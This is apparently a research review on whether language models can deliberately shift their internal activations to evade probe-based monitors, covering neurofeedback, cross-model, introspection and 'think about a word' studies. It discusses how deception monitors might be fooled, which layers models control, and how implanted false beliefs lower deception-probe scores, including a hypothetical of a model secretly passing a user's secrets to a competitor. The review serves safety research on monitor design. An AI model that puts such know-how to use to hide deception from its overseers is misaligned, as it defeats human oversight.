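Researchers adapt the method to a language model by replacing the scan with activations, the classifier with a probe, and the circle with a number or label in the conversation. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn only from the conversation.

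### A morality direction against principal components

Li and colleagues (not the team that replaced single tokens to disturb sparse autoencoder features) studied Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used 1,200 first-person sentences describing acceptable or unacceptable behaviour, half to find directions in the models' activations and half to test the models' control of those directions.

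At each layer, Li and colleagues tested one direction from a linear probe for morality and seven principal components, from the first to the 512th. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so later components capture smaller differences between sentences. Most of the seven components had little overlap with the morality direction and no obvious meaning.

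For each sentence, the researchers averaged the activations over its tokens and measured how far the average lay along the chosen direction. They labelled sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0. The model received up to 256 labelled sentences, with no explanation of the labels, and then an instruction to imitate one of the two labels. The researchers swapped the labels in half the runs so that any general effect of the digit "1" would cancel out.

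In one version of the task, the model wrote its own sentence. In the other, the researchers inserted a randomly chosen sentence and measured whether the instruction still shifted the activations while the model processed it. They reported the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose readings average 1.2 when the model imitates label 1 and 0.4 when it imitates label 0, with a standard deviation of 1.6 for both. Then d = 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. If the readings follow bell curves, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64.

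When the model wrote freely, it controlled the morality direction best, then the early principal components, then the late ones. The effects grew with the number of examples and were generally larger in bigger models and deeper layers. Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its morality readings beyond the range that ordinary sentences produce. When a sentence was inserted instead, the pattern was similar but the effects were much smaller, and close to zero in early layers. Li and colleagues suggest that the early layers may not yet have processed the instruction's meaning.

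The model controlled the morality direction better than the first principal component, which is by definition the direction along which activations vary most. Variation alone therefore can't explain the result, and meaning seems to help. The model's better control of early components than late ones is harder to interpret, because components with no obvious meaning can still differ in how meaningful they are. An early component captures large differences between sentences, so it may well track something a reader could notice, such as length or topic, while the 512th probably tracks a faint mixture of many things.

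The control was also imprecise. To measure this, Li and colleagues divided the effect on the targeted direction by the average effect across the directions they measured. A ratio of 1 means that the target moved no more than average. The ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512, so they estimate that the directions a model can control span between 32 and 128 dimensions. The smaller of the two Llama models they examined most closely has activations with 4,096 dimensions. Even for the early components, examples labelled by some other direction usually moved the component more than examples labelled by the component itself.

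Li and colleagues advise building monitors on directions that models control less well. This makes sense if a model fails to move a direction because it can't change its activations in that way. But if it fails only because it can't work out what the labels have in common, it might succeed once it learns more about the monitor.

### Writing a kind sentence is not control

Aoki and colleagues argue that the free-writing results may have little to do with activations. A model that sees kind sentences labelled 1 and unkind ones labelled 0 can work out the pattern from the text, without access to its own activations, and write another kind sentence. Kind sentences give high readings on a morality probe, so the reading goes up.

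The explanation also accounts for the ranking of the directions. Labels from the morality probe mostly agree with what a person would say about the sentences, whereas labels from the 512th component must look close to random. Li and colleagues' results from a separate task, in which the model had to predict the label of a new sentence, fit this explanation. The model's accuracy improved fastest for morality, and it did better on early components than on late ones. The model could therefore best act on the labels that were easiest for it to guess. A linear classifier with full access to the activations predicted the labels much better than the model did, so the activations contained information that the model apparently could not fully use.

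Aoki and colleagues extend the objection to inserted sentences. A model told to imitate label 1 may prepare a kind reply, and its activations may still reflect that preparation while it processes whatever sentence the researchers inserted.

The two objections have different consequences for monitoring. If a model raises its morality reading by writing something kind, its behaviour has changed, so the different score is correct and the model has not evaded the monitor. If a model lowers its immorality reading by preparing a kind reply while its actual output remains immoral, the monitor has missed a true case, whether or not the model had any insight into its activations. Li and colleagues' results with inserted sentences therefore still matter for safety even if they have a mundane explanation, though the effects are much smaller.

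### Repeating one sentence fifty times

To remove the clues in the text, Aoki and colleagues told models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model saw a score from 0 to 100 and tried to raise it, without knowing what it measured. In some sessions, the score was the probability that a probe assigned to a concept, such as positive sentiment. In others, it was 100 minus that number, so a model that could control its activations should have moved them the opposite way. In a third set, the scores were random. The researchers also asked the model after each turn, outside the main conversation, whether the sentence was positive or negative.

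In the middle layer, the sentiment readings rose over the session whichever score the model received, even a random one. A researcher who had run only the sessions that rewarded positivity could easily have mistaken this drift for control.

Four models, three concepts, five depths and two measures gave 120 comparisons between sessions with opposite rewards. In 45 of them, the difference was statistically significant and in the direction that control would produce. The table breaks these down by concept.

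| Concept | Significant for the probe's reading | Significant for the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Moral acceptability | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Truth | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

All the effects were small, with d below 0.5. Telling models that the score came from a probe on their activations didn't help. With that information, 38 comparisons were significant, compared with 45 originally, and d for the probe's reading was at most 0.25. The results also varied a lot between models. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the original 45 significant comparisons, while the larger Qwen3-32B accounted for six. The longer version of *In-Context Neurofeedback* says that the models show no *reliable* control, which fits these numbers better than the statement in its abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML that they do not demonstrate control.

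Some of the 24 significant probe results may not show control either. The tests looked only for differences in the expected direction, and at least 11 of the 60 comparisons of probe readings had p-values above 0.99, as they would if the readings had clearly moved the wrong way. The feedback therefore seems to shift activations for reasons unrelated to the model's goal, and some of those shifts will happen to be in the right direction.

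The higher count for sentiment could have a similar explanation. If a probe gives a sentence a 70% chance of being positive, the model is shown a score of 70 when the experiment rewards positivity and 30 when it rewards negativity. High scores might themselves shift the activations slightly toward positive sentiment, and low scores toward negative, which would look like control. The sessions with random scores don't rule this out, since their scores average about 50. The researchers also chose neutral sentences for the sentiment test so that readings could move either way, and the reading for a neutral film review may be easier to shift than the reading for a plainly false statement. So the table is poor evidence that sentiment is intrinsically easier to control than truth.

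### Letting another model do the writing

Aoki and colleagues showed that guessing could explain the earlier results, but not that it did. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separating the model that writes (the "writer") from the model whose activations produce the score (the "subject"). If a model has special access to its own activations, it should raise its own scores more than another equally skilled model can raise them.

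The study used 42 ways of computing a score, called readouts, most of which were designed to be hard to guess from the text.

| Family | Readouts | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | 6 | Sentiment, morality or truth, at two depths |
| Principal component bands | 12 | Random directions among the 20th to 3,000th components |
| Encoder residuals | 12 | Directions in the part of the activations that a separate text-reading model can't reconstruct from the words |
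| Trajectory geometry | 12 | How sharply the activations turn, or how abruptly they change, from one token to the next |

They rescaled each readout so that the median score on ordinary sentences was 50 and the 1st and 99th percentiles were 100 points apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 21.5 points.

In the free-writing experiment, five models each wrote sentences for all five subject models, including themselves. On each of 20 turns, the writer produced a new sentence of 10 to 20 words and then saw its score. In one session, Qwen3.5-27B tried to raise a score based on a band of principal components. A sentence about an ancient library scored 78 and the next one, about a mysterious artifact, scored 21, a difference that a human reader would struggle to explain.

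Even so, two of the five models learned to move such scores. By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts an average of 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own an average of 11. The average shifts for the other three were within a point of zero. These figures are differences from matching sessions with random scores, so they exclude ordinary drift.

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether a model had an advantage when writing for itself. They modelled each result as the sum of an overall average, the writer's skill and the subject's susceptibility, and estimated these from the pairs in which the writer and subject were different models. Suppose the average effect is 5 points, a model does 9 points better than average as a writer, and its own readouts move 2 points more than average whoever is writing. Its predicted effect on itself is then 5 + 9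 + 2 = 16 points. If the actual effect were 24, the extra 8 points would suggest that the model has special access to its own activations. In the real data, no model had an excess significantly above zero, and Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' readouts about as much as their own.

Most of the 24 points seem to come from learning, by trial and error, which sentences score well. If subjects were instead adjusting how they process each sentence, Gemma's scores should have moved even when a poor writer supplied the sentences, because Gemma read the same instructions and scores. But sentences written by Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B didn't move any model's readouts, including Gemma's and Qwen's.

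### Do the concept probes move more than the rest?

Comparing the six concept probes with the other 36 readouts would be the most direct test of whether models control meaningful directions better. Baldelli and colleagues plot the results by family, but their written findings concern depth and averages over all 42 readouts. They draw no conclusion about whether the concept probes moved more.

The averages do put a limit on how much meaning can matter when a model writes freely. The concept probes make up only a seventh of the readouts, so if nothing else had moved, Gemma would have had to shift them by 24 × 7 = 168 points each, well outside the normal range. Suppose instead that it pushed all six by 50 points, roughly from the middle of the usual range to its edge. The remaining 36 readouts would still have had to move by

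(42 × 24 − 6 × 50) / 36 ≈ 20 points

on average. A strong writer can therefore move directions that have no known meaning, as long as it gets enough feedback.

This changes how one should read the ranking that Li and colleagues found. Their models had one attempt at imitating a label, after seeing examples that were easy to interpret for morality and hard to interpret for a late principal component. Gemma had 19 attempts and a numerical score after each one. Newer models may also simply be better at this kind of search. The directions that looked uncontrollable in 2025 may have been ones for which the model had too little information to guess what to write. (The two experiments differ in models, texts and scoring, so this comparison is suggestive at best.)

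### What remains when the text can't change

Baldelli and colleagues then tested ten models with a fixed sentence inserted as the model's reply on each of 30 turns. They compared sessions in which the model was trying to raise the score with sessions in which it was trying to lower it. Three models showed small but statistically significant control. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap between raising and lowering, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The gaps for the other seven were within 0.2 points of zero.

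The 1.8-point gap is between opposite goals, so it amounts to only about 0.9 points in each direction, whereas Gemma's 24-point change in free writing was all in one direction. Gemma was also better than Qwen3.5-27B at moving scores in free writing but worse with a fixed sentence. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but this difference is consistent with the two tasks relying on different abilities.

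A 0.9-point reduction in scores would do little to help a model evade a monitor. If a monitor catches 75% of true cases at 1% false positives, and those cases' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 21.5 points, lowering every score by 0.9 points would reduce recall to about 74%. A 24-point reduction would cut it to 33%, but models have managed shifts of that size only by changing what they write.

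When the sentence is fixed, we can no longer tell from the averages whether meaning matters. An average gap of 1.8 points across all 42 readouts could come from gaps of about 13 points on the six concept probes and none on the others, or from small gaps on all 42. Baldelli and colleagues do report that readouts a third of the way through the network barely moved and that most of the effect was two thirds of the way through.

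That fits the near-zero effects that Li and colleagues found in early layers. If the pattern holds generally, monitors for low-level concepts have an advantage, because they can probably read early layers, where the model has little control, while a deception probe may have to read later ones. But Aoki and colleagues' results show little trend with depth. Of their 12 comparisons of probe readings at each depth, four were significant at the first layer, four a quarter of the way through, six at the middle, and five at each of the two deepest points. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, so they don't contradict the other two studies, but they do weaken the case for early layers.

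### No model lowered the safety monitors

Developers don't build monitors on random directions, so Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-sentence experiment with monitors for six concepts: untruthfulness, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. They trained each monitor on one dataset and used another to choose the best layer. AUROC on held-out data ranged from 0.71 to 0.97, and the deception monitor scored lowest for every model.

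The monitor already flagged the sentences to some degree. In one case, a pet-shop salesperson with a quota tells a customer that an unhealthy breed of dog is unusually long-lived. Eight models had to give such an answer 20 times, word for word, while trying to raise or lower the monitor's score. In half the conditions, they knew which concept the monitor detected and received a suggestion for how to move the score.

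Averaged over the six monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed. Only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive result, scoring about one point higher when told to raise the score than when told to lower it. Both scores were higher than in the sessions that showed random scores. This difference between the two instructions appeared only when the model was not told what the monitor measured.

When researchers told models what the monitor detected and asked them to lower its score, the score often went up. A plausible reason is that an instruction about hiding deception itself mentions deception, and traces of that concept carry over to the tokens the monitor reads. Baldelli and colleagues connect this result to Kowalski and colleagues' finding that models told not to think of a concept can at best reduce its signal to the level it would have had without any mention of the concept.

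Letting models reason before each repetition didn't produce lasting control either. The results became much noisier, with average gaps of up to 5 points in both directions. One problem may be that models misunderstand the score. In a sample of its reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B had received 34 for a false statement about a comic-book character. It took the score as a sign that its answer was partly correct and checked whether it had repeated the sentence exactly. A model that thinks the score measures how well it followed the instruction is unlikely to look for a way to change its activations.

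Formal style and deception are the closest these experiments come to a low-level and an abstract concept. A reader can judge formality from the sentence alone, while the salesperson's answer is deceptive only because of what the salesperson knows. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B had a lasting effect on only two kinds of individual monitor, those for deception and negative sentiment. This is weak evidence that deception is easier to control than formality, because Qwen3.5-27B was one of eight models and its overall effect came from raising scores. With 96 combinations of model, monitor and disclosure, a couple of lasting effects could be luck. The deception monitors were also worse to begin with, which makes differences in control hard to separate from differences in quality.

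Drift was a larger problem for these monitors. As the model repeated the same sentence, the scores changed by tens of points whether the feedback was real or random, far more than any model changed them on purpose. A monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore miss a deceptive answer late in a long conversation that it would have caught at the start, even if the model made no attempt to hide it.

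All three teams studied open models with at most 70 billion parameters and kept their weights fixed. The strongest models of late 2026 may have more control over their activations, and Baldelli and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning can teach a model to evade activation monitors. They consider their set-up easier than real evasion because the model sees the monitor's reading after every attempt. Failure to evade the monitor under those conditions is fairly reassuring about the models they tested.

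### Controllable or easy to guess

When models write freely, the evidence favours the view that they move the scores by guessing what kind of text will work. Outsiders moved the scores as well as the subjects did, and a good writer with enough feedback moved scores even on directions with no known meaning. A clear meaning probably makes the search much shorter, because the model can tell from a few examples what kind of sentence to write. When the text is fixed, meaning may give the model more control over its activations, but any advantage is small in the models tested so far.

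This makes the advice to monitor less controllable directions harder to follow than it sounds. The 512th principal component may be hard for a model to move on purpose, but it is also a poor indicator of deception. A useful monitor has to read something that correlates with the behaviour, and that correlation gives the model a way to guess what the monitor reads. The advice is more useful when several directions represent the same concept about equally well, as seems to be the case for refusal. A builder could then test how far the model can move each direction with the text held fixed, and monitor the one that moves least.

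None of these studies directly compares abstract concepts with low-level ones. HTML and deception are both meaningful, so comparing meaningful directions with meaningless ones doesn't separate them. It is easier to guess what raises the score for HTML, which should make that monitor easier to evade. But a page without tags is no longer HTML, whereas a model can word the same lie in many ways, some of which may score lower. Li and colleagues expect real evasion to fall between writing freely and repeating a fixed sentence, probably closer to writing freely. That seems right for deception, but HTML is closer to the fixed sentence. An experiment could measure which monitor is easier to evade by letting models choose their words and checking that they still told the lie or produced a working page.

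## Thinking of a word on instruction: concrete and abstract words compared

In the neurofeedback experiments, models mostly had to work out from a score what to change. In a simpler test, researchers name the concept. They ask a model to copy a sentence exactly and, while writing it, either to think about an unrelated word such as "bread" or to avoid thinking about it. The model writes the same sentence both times, so any difference in its activations on those tokens comes from the instruction. The researchers measure how strongly the activations point in the direction for the word.

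If models could raise and lower their internal representations of abstract words more easily than those of concrete words in this test, that would be a reason to worry about monitors for abstract concepts. The two main studies of the task don't make that comparison. One compares abstract and concrete words, but on models' ability to notice a word that researchers have inserted into their activations. The other carefully measures how well 25 models control these representations, but nearly all its words are concrete.

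### The copying task

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave the task to a range of Anthropic's Claude models and measured the word's signal by cosine similarity, which captures how closely the activations align with the word's direction, regardless of their magnitude. In every model, the signal was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about". In most models, the signal after "don't think about" was still above the level for unrelated words, so mentioning a word seems to raise its signal.

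Promising Claude Opus 4.1 a reward if it thought about aquariums had nearly the same effect as telling it to think about them. Switching between "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" had much less effect, or none. So the model was responding to what it was supposed to do, not just to whether the word appeared in a positive or negative phrase.

Lindsey suggests a fairly mundane mechanism, in which some attention heads probably carry earlier words forward to later tokens all the time, at a low level. An instruction to think about a word may mark it as worth attending to, much as an instruction to write about it would. If so, we would expect models to be good at raising a word's signal but poor at pushing it below its level when the word is never mentioned, because at that level there would be no earlier mention to stop carrying forward.

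Most of the 50 words in this experiment are concrete (denim, milk, volcanoes), but a few are abstract (sadness, secrecy, peace). The results are averages over all 50 words, with no breakdown by category, so they don't show whether Claude can control its thinking about abstract words better than about concrete ones.

### Which inserted words a model notices

The comparison of categories comes from a different experiment in the same paper, which tests whether a model can notice a change to its own activations. The researcher tells the model that on half the trials a "thought" about a specific word will be injected into its mind, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On the trials with an injection, the researcher adds the word's direction to the residual stream from just before the question through the end of the answer.

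A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer and said it had noticed something before naming the right word or a closely related one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. With nothing injected, the ordinary Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

Lindsey then tested Opus 4.1 on five lists of 50 words each.

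| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Famous people | Marie Curie, Genghis Khan, Plato |
| Countries | Peru, Finland, Japan |
| Concrete nouns | Hats, pencils, bridges |
| Abstract nouns | Justice, betrayal, tradition |
| Verbs | Whispering, sinking, cooking |

The model did best on abstract nouns and had some success in every category. The paper plots the success rates but doesn't give the numbers. The comparison covers one model at one layer and one injection strength.

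Several things besides abstractness could explain the result. Many of the abstract nouns are emotionally charged (evil, betrayal, courage), while concrete nouns such as "ceilings" generally aren't. Lindsey mentions an impression that the model notices emotional concepts especially easily. The abstract list also has many near-synonyms, such as liberty and freedom, or ethics and morality. The grader accepted closely related answers, so a vague reply about fairness could count for several of these words, but a reply would have to be more specific to count for "pencils".

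The way the directions were built may also favour abstract nouns. Each direction is a word's activations minus the average over a set of comparison words, and roughly six in seven of those words are concrete (desks, gondolas, bacon). Suppose activations have one entry that is 1 for abstract words and 0 for concrete ones, and another that holds the word's particular meaning, with size 1. The first entry then averages about 0.14 over the comparison words. A concrete word's direction is (−0.14, 1), with length 1.01, and an abstract word's is (0.86, 1), with length 1.32. Unless the experimenter rescales the directions to the same length, injecting both at the same strength pushes the activations about 30% further for the abstract word. The real difference may be smaller or absent, but a fair comparison would have to rule it out.

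### Noticing an intrusion without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that something odd has happened to their activations but can't tell what. They repeated the injection experiment with 821 nouns on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama in 31.7%. But Qwen also named the right word in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

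The models often repeated the same wrong guess. Qwen named a wrong word 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected words, averaging 4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point concreteness scale. The models seem to fall back on common, pleasant, concrete things when they guess wrong. If they could partly read the content of an injection, their mistakes should at least resemble it.

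Three further experiments distinguish noticing an injection from naming the injected word. When the researchers put the word into the conversation beforehand, Qwen's rate of correct naming at one layer rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in noticing at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. When they stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen noticed about as often but mentioned the right word much less, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. The continuing injection seems to gradually push the model into saying the word, as it would in any conversation.

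Some of the apparent noticing is also a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. With the same injections, Qwen said that it could feel its hands in up to 29% of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in up to 16%. Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real effect, because those rates are below the rate for injected thoughts at the same layers.

Other work suggests that models can access some of the content. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the injection ended before the question, and the model had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. Its choices carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect performance. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of the injection persist in the stored activations and could affect the choice without the model recognising them as an injected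 thought. That distinction may not matter much for monitoring, because any process that responds to the content of an activation could in principle also help change it.

A habit of guessing common concrete words should, if anything, raise the score for concrete nouns through lucky guesses, so it can't explain why Opus 4.1 did better on abstract ones. The words that the two open models detected most often also tend to be abstract. Qwen's top ten includes "effect", "situation" and "reaction", and Llama's includes "privilege", "coincidence" and "success". But the lists also include concrete words like "editor", "artist" and "forest", and ten words out of 821 is a small sample.

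Abstractness may not be the property that matters. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B and compared the directions for concepts the model often detected with those for concepts it usually missed. The difference between the two groups of directions correlated at about 0.6 with how readily the model could put a concept into words. This difference also pointed towards words like "facts" and "knowledge" and away from "confused" and "ambiguous". Some concrete nouns are harder to put into words than some abstract ones, so the advantage of abstract nouns in Opus 4.1 could come from the particular words chosen.

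The same study found that noticing and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms in different layers. Removing the model's refusal direction raised the rate of noticing from 10.8% to 63.8% and the rate of false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The original model had apparently registered many injections that its answers denied. Differences between categories could therefore partly reflect how readily a model reports each kind of thought.

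Even a solid advantage for abstract nouns would be weak evidence about evasion. A model could notice something unusual without being able to determine which way to move its activations. Lindsey also expects the mechanisms behind noticing and control to be very different, and thinks control may not require introspection.

### Bread, denim and dynasties in 25 models

Kowalski and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of control itself. They gave the copying task to 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters, using 50 neutral sentences and ten words: denim, lightning, volcanoes, bread, trees, cameras, vegetables, milk, dynasties and deserts. They describe the words as concrete, which fits all of them except perhaps "dynasties".

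They measured control with d′, which resembles the Cohen's d from the neurofeedback experiments but divides by the standard deviation across sentences with no instruction. A d′ of 6 means "think about bread" raised bread's signal by six of those standard deviations. For "do not think about", they reversed the sign, so a positive number means the signal fell below its level with no instruction. The table gives results for six of the models, each at the layer where the effect was largest.

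| Model | Rise after "think about" | Fall after "do not think about" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 |
| GLM 5.2 744B | 7.11 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Most models raised the signal a lot but barely lowered it below the starting level, as the mundane mechanism would predict. Only Gemma 4 31B lowered it by more than 0.6. Choosing the best layer also slightly inflates the small numbers.

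Models could also set the signal to intermediate levels. When Kowalski and colleagues asked for an intensity of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, most models produced signals whose strengths were in roughly the right order. A model that can do this might be able to keep a signal just below a monitor's threshold, if it knew where the threshold was.

Larger models did not have more control, and within most families newer models had less. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and oldest models, had the best overall score. This is reassuring only if the newer models really have less control, and the signal is the only evidence of whether a model "thought about bread". A low reading after "think about" could mean that the model didn't follow the instruction, or that it did so in a way that this direction doesn't capture. Kowalski and colleagues raise the second possibility, and a different tool for reading activations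 also worked poorly on the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B.

### What the probes caught

Kowalski and colleagues tested whether ordinary monitors could detect the difference. They trained a linear probe for each word on separate text and set its threshold to flag 1% of the trials with no instruction. Across the nine models tested, the probes flagged nearly all the "think about" trials, except on the two newest architectures. They flagged only 5–21% of the "do not think about" trials.

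More elaborate monitors showed the same pattern. One of them, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. For Gemma 3 27B, its descriptions mentioned the word in 32% of "think about" trials and in none of 500 "do not think about" trials. Because it missed the word in about two thirds of the "think about" trials, it is a weak test of whether the model can hide the word.

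Dividing activations by their length might be a simple way to improve a linear probe. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the activations after "do not think about" still pointed towards the word more than usual, but they were also shorter, and the two effects roughly cancelled. For example, if the cosine similarity rises from 0.10 to 0.11 while the length falls from 100 to 91, the signal along the word's direction stays at about 10. A linear probe's output would not change, while the output of a probe that divided by the length would rise by 10%. It is unclear whether that would be enough to catch many more cases.

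Kowalski and colleagues caution that representations of deception, or of being tested, "might be more distributed and therefore harder to control". They also note that their probes were not trained against evasion, and that a monitor reading the prompt would immediately detect the instruction.

### Where in the network models have control

Within the deeper half of the network, where models have most of their control, the effect of "think about" was largest between 85% and 100% of the way through the network for 19 of the 25 models. In Claude Opus 4.1, however, the signal returned to its baseline by the final layer, so how the effect varies with depth depends on the model and perhaps on the measure.

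No model could target a particular layer. When told to think about a word "only at layer n", models raised the signal no more at that layer than at others (d′ was at most 0.054). Models could place a word roughly at the start, middle or end of a sentence, but they couldn't restrict it to punctuation or adjectives when asked. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that monitor builders could exploit this by reading layers outside the range that models control.

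Probing an early layer mostly suits low-level concepts. If a probe detects capital letters at the first layer, later layers can't change its score, because layers can't affect the ones before them. The model can lower the score only by writing in lower case. However, a text filter could do most of what such a probe does.

A builder has fewer layers to choose from when monitoring abstract concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds that meaningful content about what the model is thinking appears only after roughly the first third of the network, and that abstract concepts give way in the last few layers to whatever the model is about to say. A builder could therefore read abstract concepts in the middle layers, before the model's control peaks. But some of those layers are in the second half of the network, where control begins to rise, so they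 offer less protection than the first layer does for capital letters.

This also bears on the idea that deception is harder to hide from a monitor because its signal is distributed. If the signal is spread over many layers, including some in the first half, models may be unable to suppress all of it. Spreading it over many tokens may help the monitor less, because most models could raise a word's signal on every type of token at once, and they seem to control a signal better across all tokens than on selected ones.

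### Absence and concealment

The figure of 5–21% is less alarming than it sounds because the model had nothing to hide. It can copy "The kettle whistled; steam filled the small room" without thinking of bread. If a model follows the instruction by not representing bread, a bread probe should give it a low score, and that score shouldn't count as a miss.

The same figure could also count against the probes in the opposite way. The probes raised an alarm on 1% of trials in which nobody mentioned the word. If the instruction "do not think about bread" had removed every trace of the word, they should have flagged about 1% of the trials with that instruction too, but they flagged 5% to 21%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a leftover signal of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 standard deviations. The probes missed at least 79% of cases if the models were still thinking about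 bread, but if they weren't, mentioning it raised the false alarm rate to as much as 21%.

A drop in the score counts as concealment only if the model was using the concept and continues to use it as the score falls.

| Situation | Is the concept in use? | Score | What the monitor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sentence while thinking about bread | Yes, because of the instruction | High | Caught it |
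| Copying a sentence after "do not think about bread" | Probably not | Low | Correctly stayed silent |
| Planning a lie while suppressing the signal for deception | Yes | Low | Missed it |

The copying task covers the first two rows, and only the third is evasion.

Kowalski and colleagues ran one experiment with a demanding task, in which Gemma 3 27B had to factorise the derivatives of polynomials while thinking about an unrelated word. The problems came at five levels of difficulty, with accuracy falling from 96% to 11%. The model still raised the word's signal on most of them, and its accuracy was no worse than without the instruction. However, the word was irrelevant to the task, and the model was adding a signal instead of removing one. The result suggests that models have spare capacity for an extra thought, but it doesn't show that they could suppress the idea of a polynomial while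 factorising one.

The signal in the copying task may sit mostly in that spare capacity. It was strongest on punctuation and on small words such as "the", which need to carry little information for the copy to succeed. A concept that the task requires would presumably also appear in the activations used to perform it, and hiding it there could harm performance much more.

Interventions provide some evidence for this. *Verbalizable Representations* identifies a set of directions linked to words that a model is ready to output, even if it doesn't output them. When the researchers suppressed these representations from outside, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did worse at more complex reasoning. Suppressing a whole class of representations is much cruder than hiding one concept, but the result fits the idea that hiding deception impairs a model more when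 the lie takes planning.

Baldelli and colleagues ran what is probably the closest test of actual concealment so far. Models had to repeat deceptive sentences while lowering a deception monitor's score, and on average none managed it. But the researchers supplied the sentences, so the models didn't need to plan the deception. A better test would require the model to think of a word to get the answer, without writing it down. For example, a model could be asked to count the letters in the word for what Brutus did to Caesar, without writing "betrayal", while keeping a probe's score for that word low. A matched question could do the same for "bread". If accuracy fell further for one word than the other at the same probe score, that word would be harder to hide.

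### Thinking of betrayal is not betraying

Even this improved test would compare two topics. The direction for "betrayal" is taken just before a model answers "Tell me about betrayal", so it should be strong whenever the model is about to discuss the subject. That is different from detecting whether the model is betraying someone. The scores below are guesses, but they illustrate how discussing betrayal and betraying someone could produce different scores.

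| What the model does | Likely score for the word "betrayal" | Does it betray anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a sentence while thinking about betrayal | High | No |
| Summarises the plot of *Julius Caesar* | High | No |
| Passes a user's secrets to a competitor as a routine step in a task | Perhaps low | Yes |

As topics, "betrayal" and "bread" are similar in the ways that matter most for deception monitors. A reader can tell whether a text is about either one without knowing what the model believes or wants. Abstract nouns cover more varied situations than concrete ones, so comparing the two could show something about the effect of a concept's breadth. It would show much less about how hard it is to monitor a property that readers can't determine from the text.

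Another of Lindsey's examples comes closer to that. To make a direction for capital letters, Lindsey compared activations on a prompt written in capitals with those on a control prompt. The direction therefore tracks how a text is written rather than whether it is about capital letters. Injecting it led Opus 4.1 to report a thought about loudness or shouting, so even this plain property has a more abstract side. Researchers could build a direction for deception in the same way, from matched honest and deceptive replies, as long as the pairs don't also differ in some simpler way.

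Researchers could then instruct a model to lower each signal while it keeps writing in capitals or deceiving someone. In early layers, the signal for capitals should hardly move, because the tokens themselves contain it. The signal for deception could move more, unless the deception depends on it, because the tokens don't determine it in the same way.

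## Monitors for intent when the model believes it is doing right

Whether a model is being deceptive depends on what it believes, unlike whether it is writing in Finnish. If a model that lies by telling people to bake cakes at 450°F comes to believe that this temperature is right, it is mistaken but no longer lying. Training that changes a model's beliefs can therefore lower a deception monitor's score without changing what the model says or making it hide anything.

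Probes for harm may have the same problem to some degree, because a model can give harmful advice without representing that advice as harmful. By contrast, a model has to represent Finnish in some way to write it.

### Changing a belief changes the reading

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false beliefs and tested whether truth probes classified those beliefs as true. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as common knowledge. Linear probes trained on ordinary facts then mostly classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

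Retraining the probe recovered some of the signal. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained new probes to separate true statements from false ones, testing each probe on a topic it had not seen. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Even the correct identifications may not show that the model disbelieved the false facts, because the probes could have responded to quirks of the invented documents.

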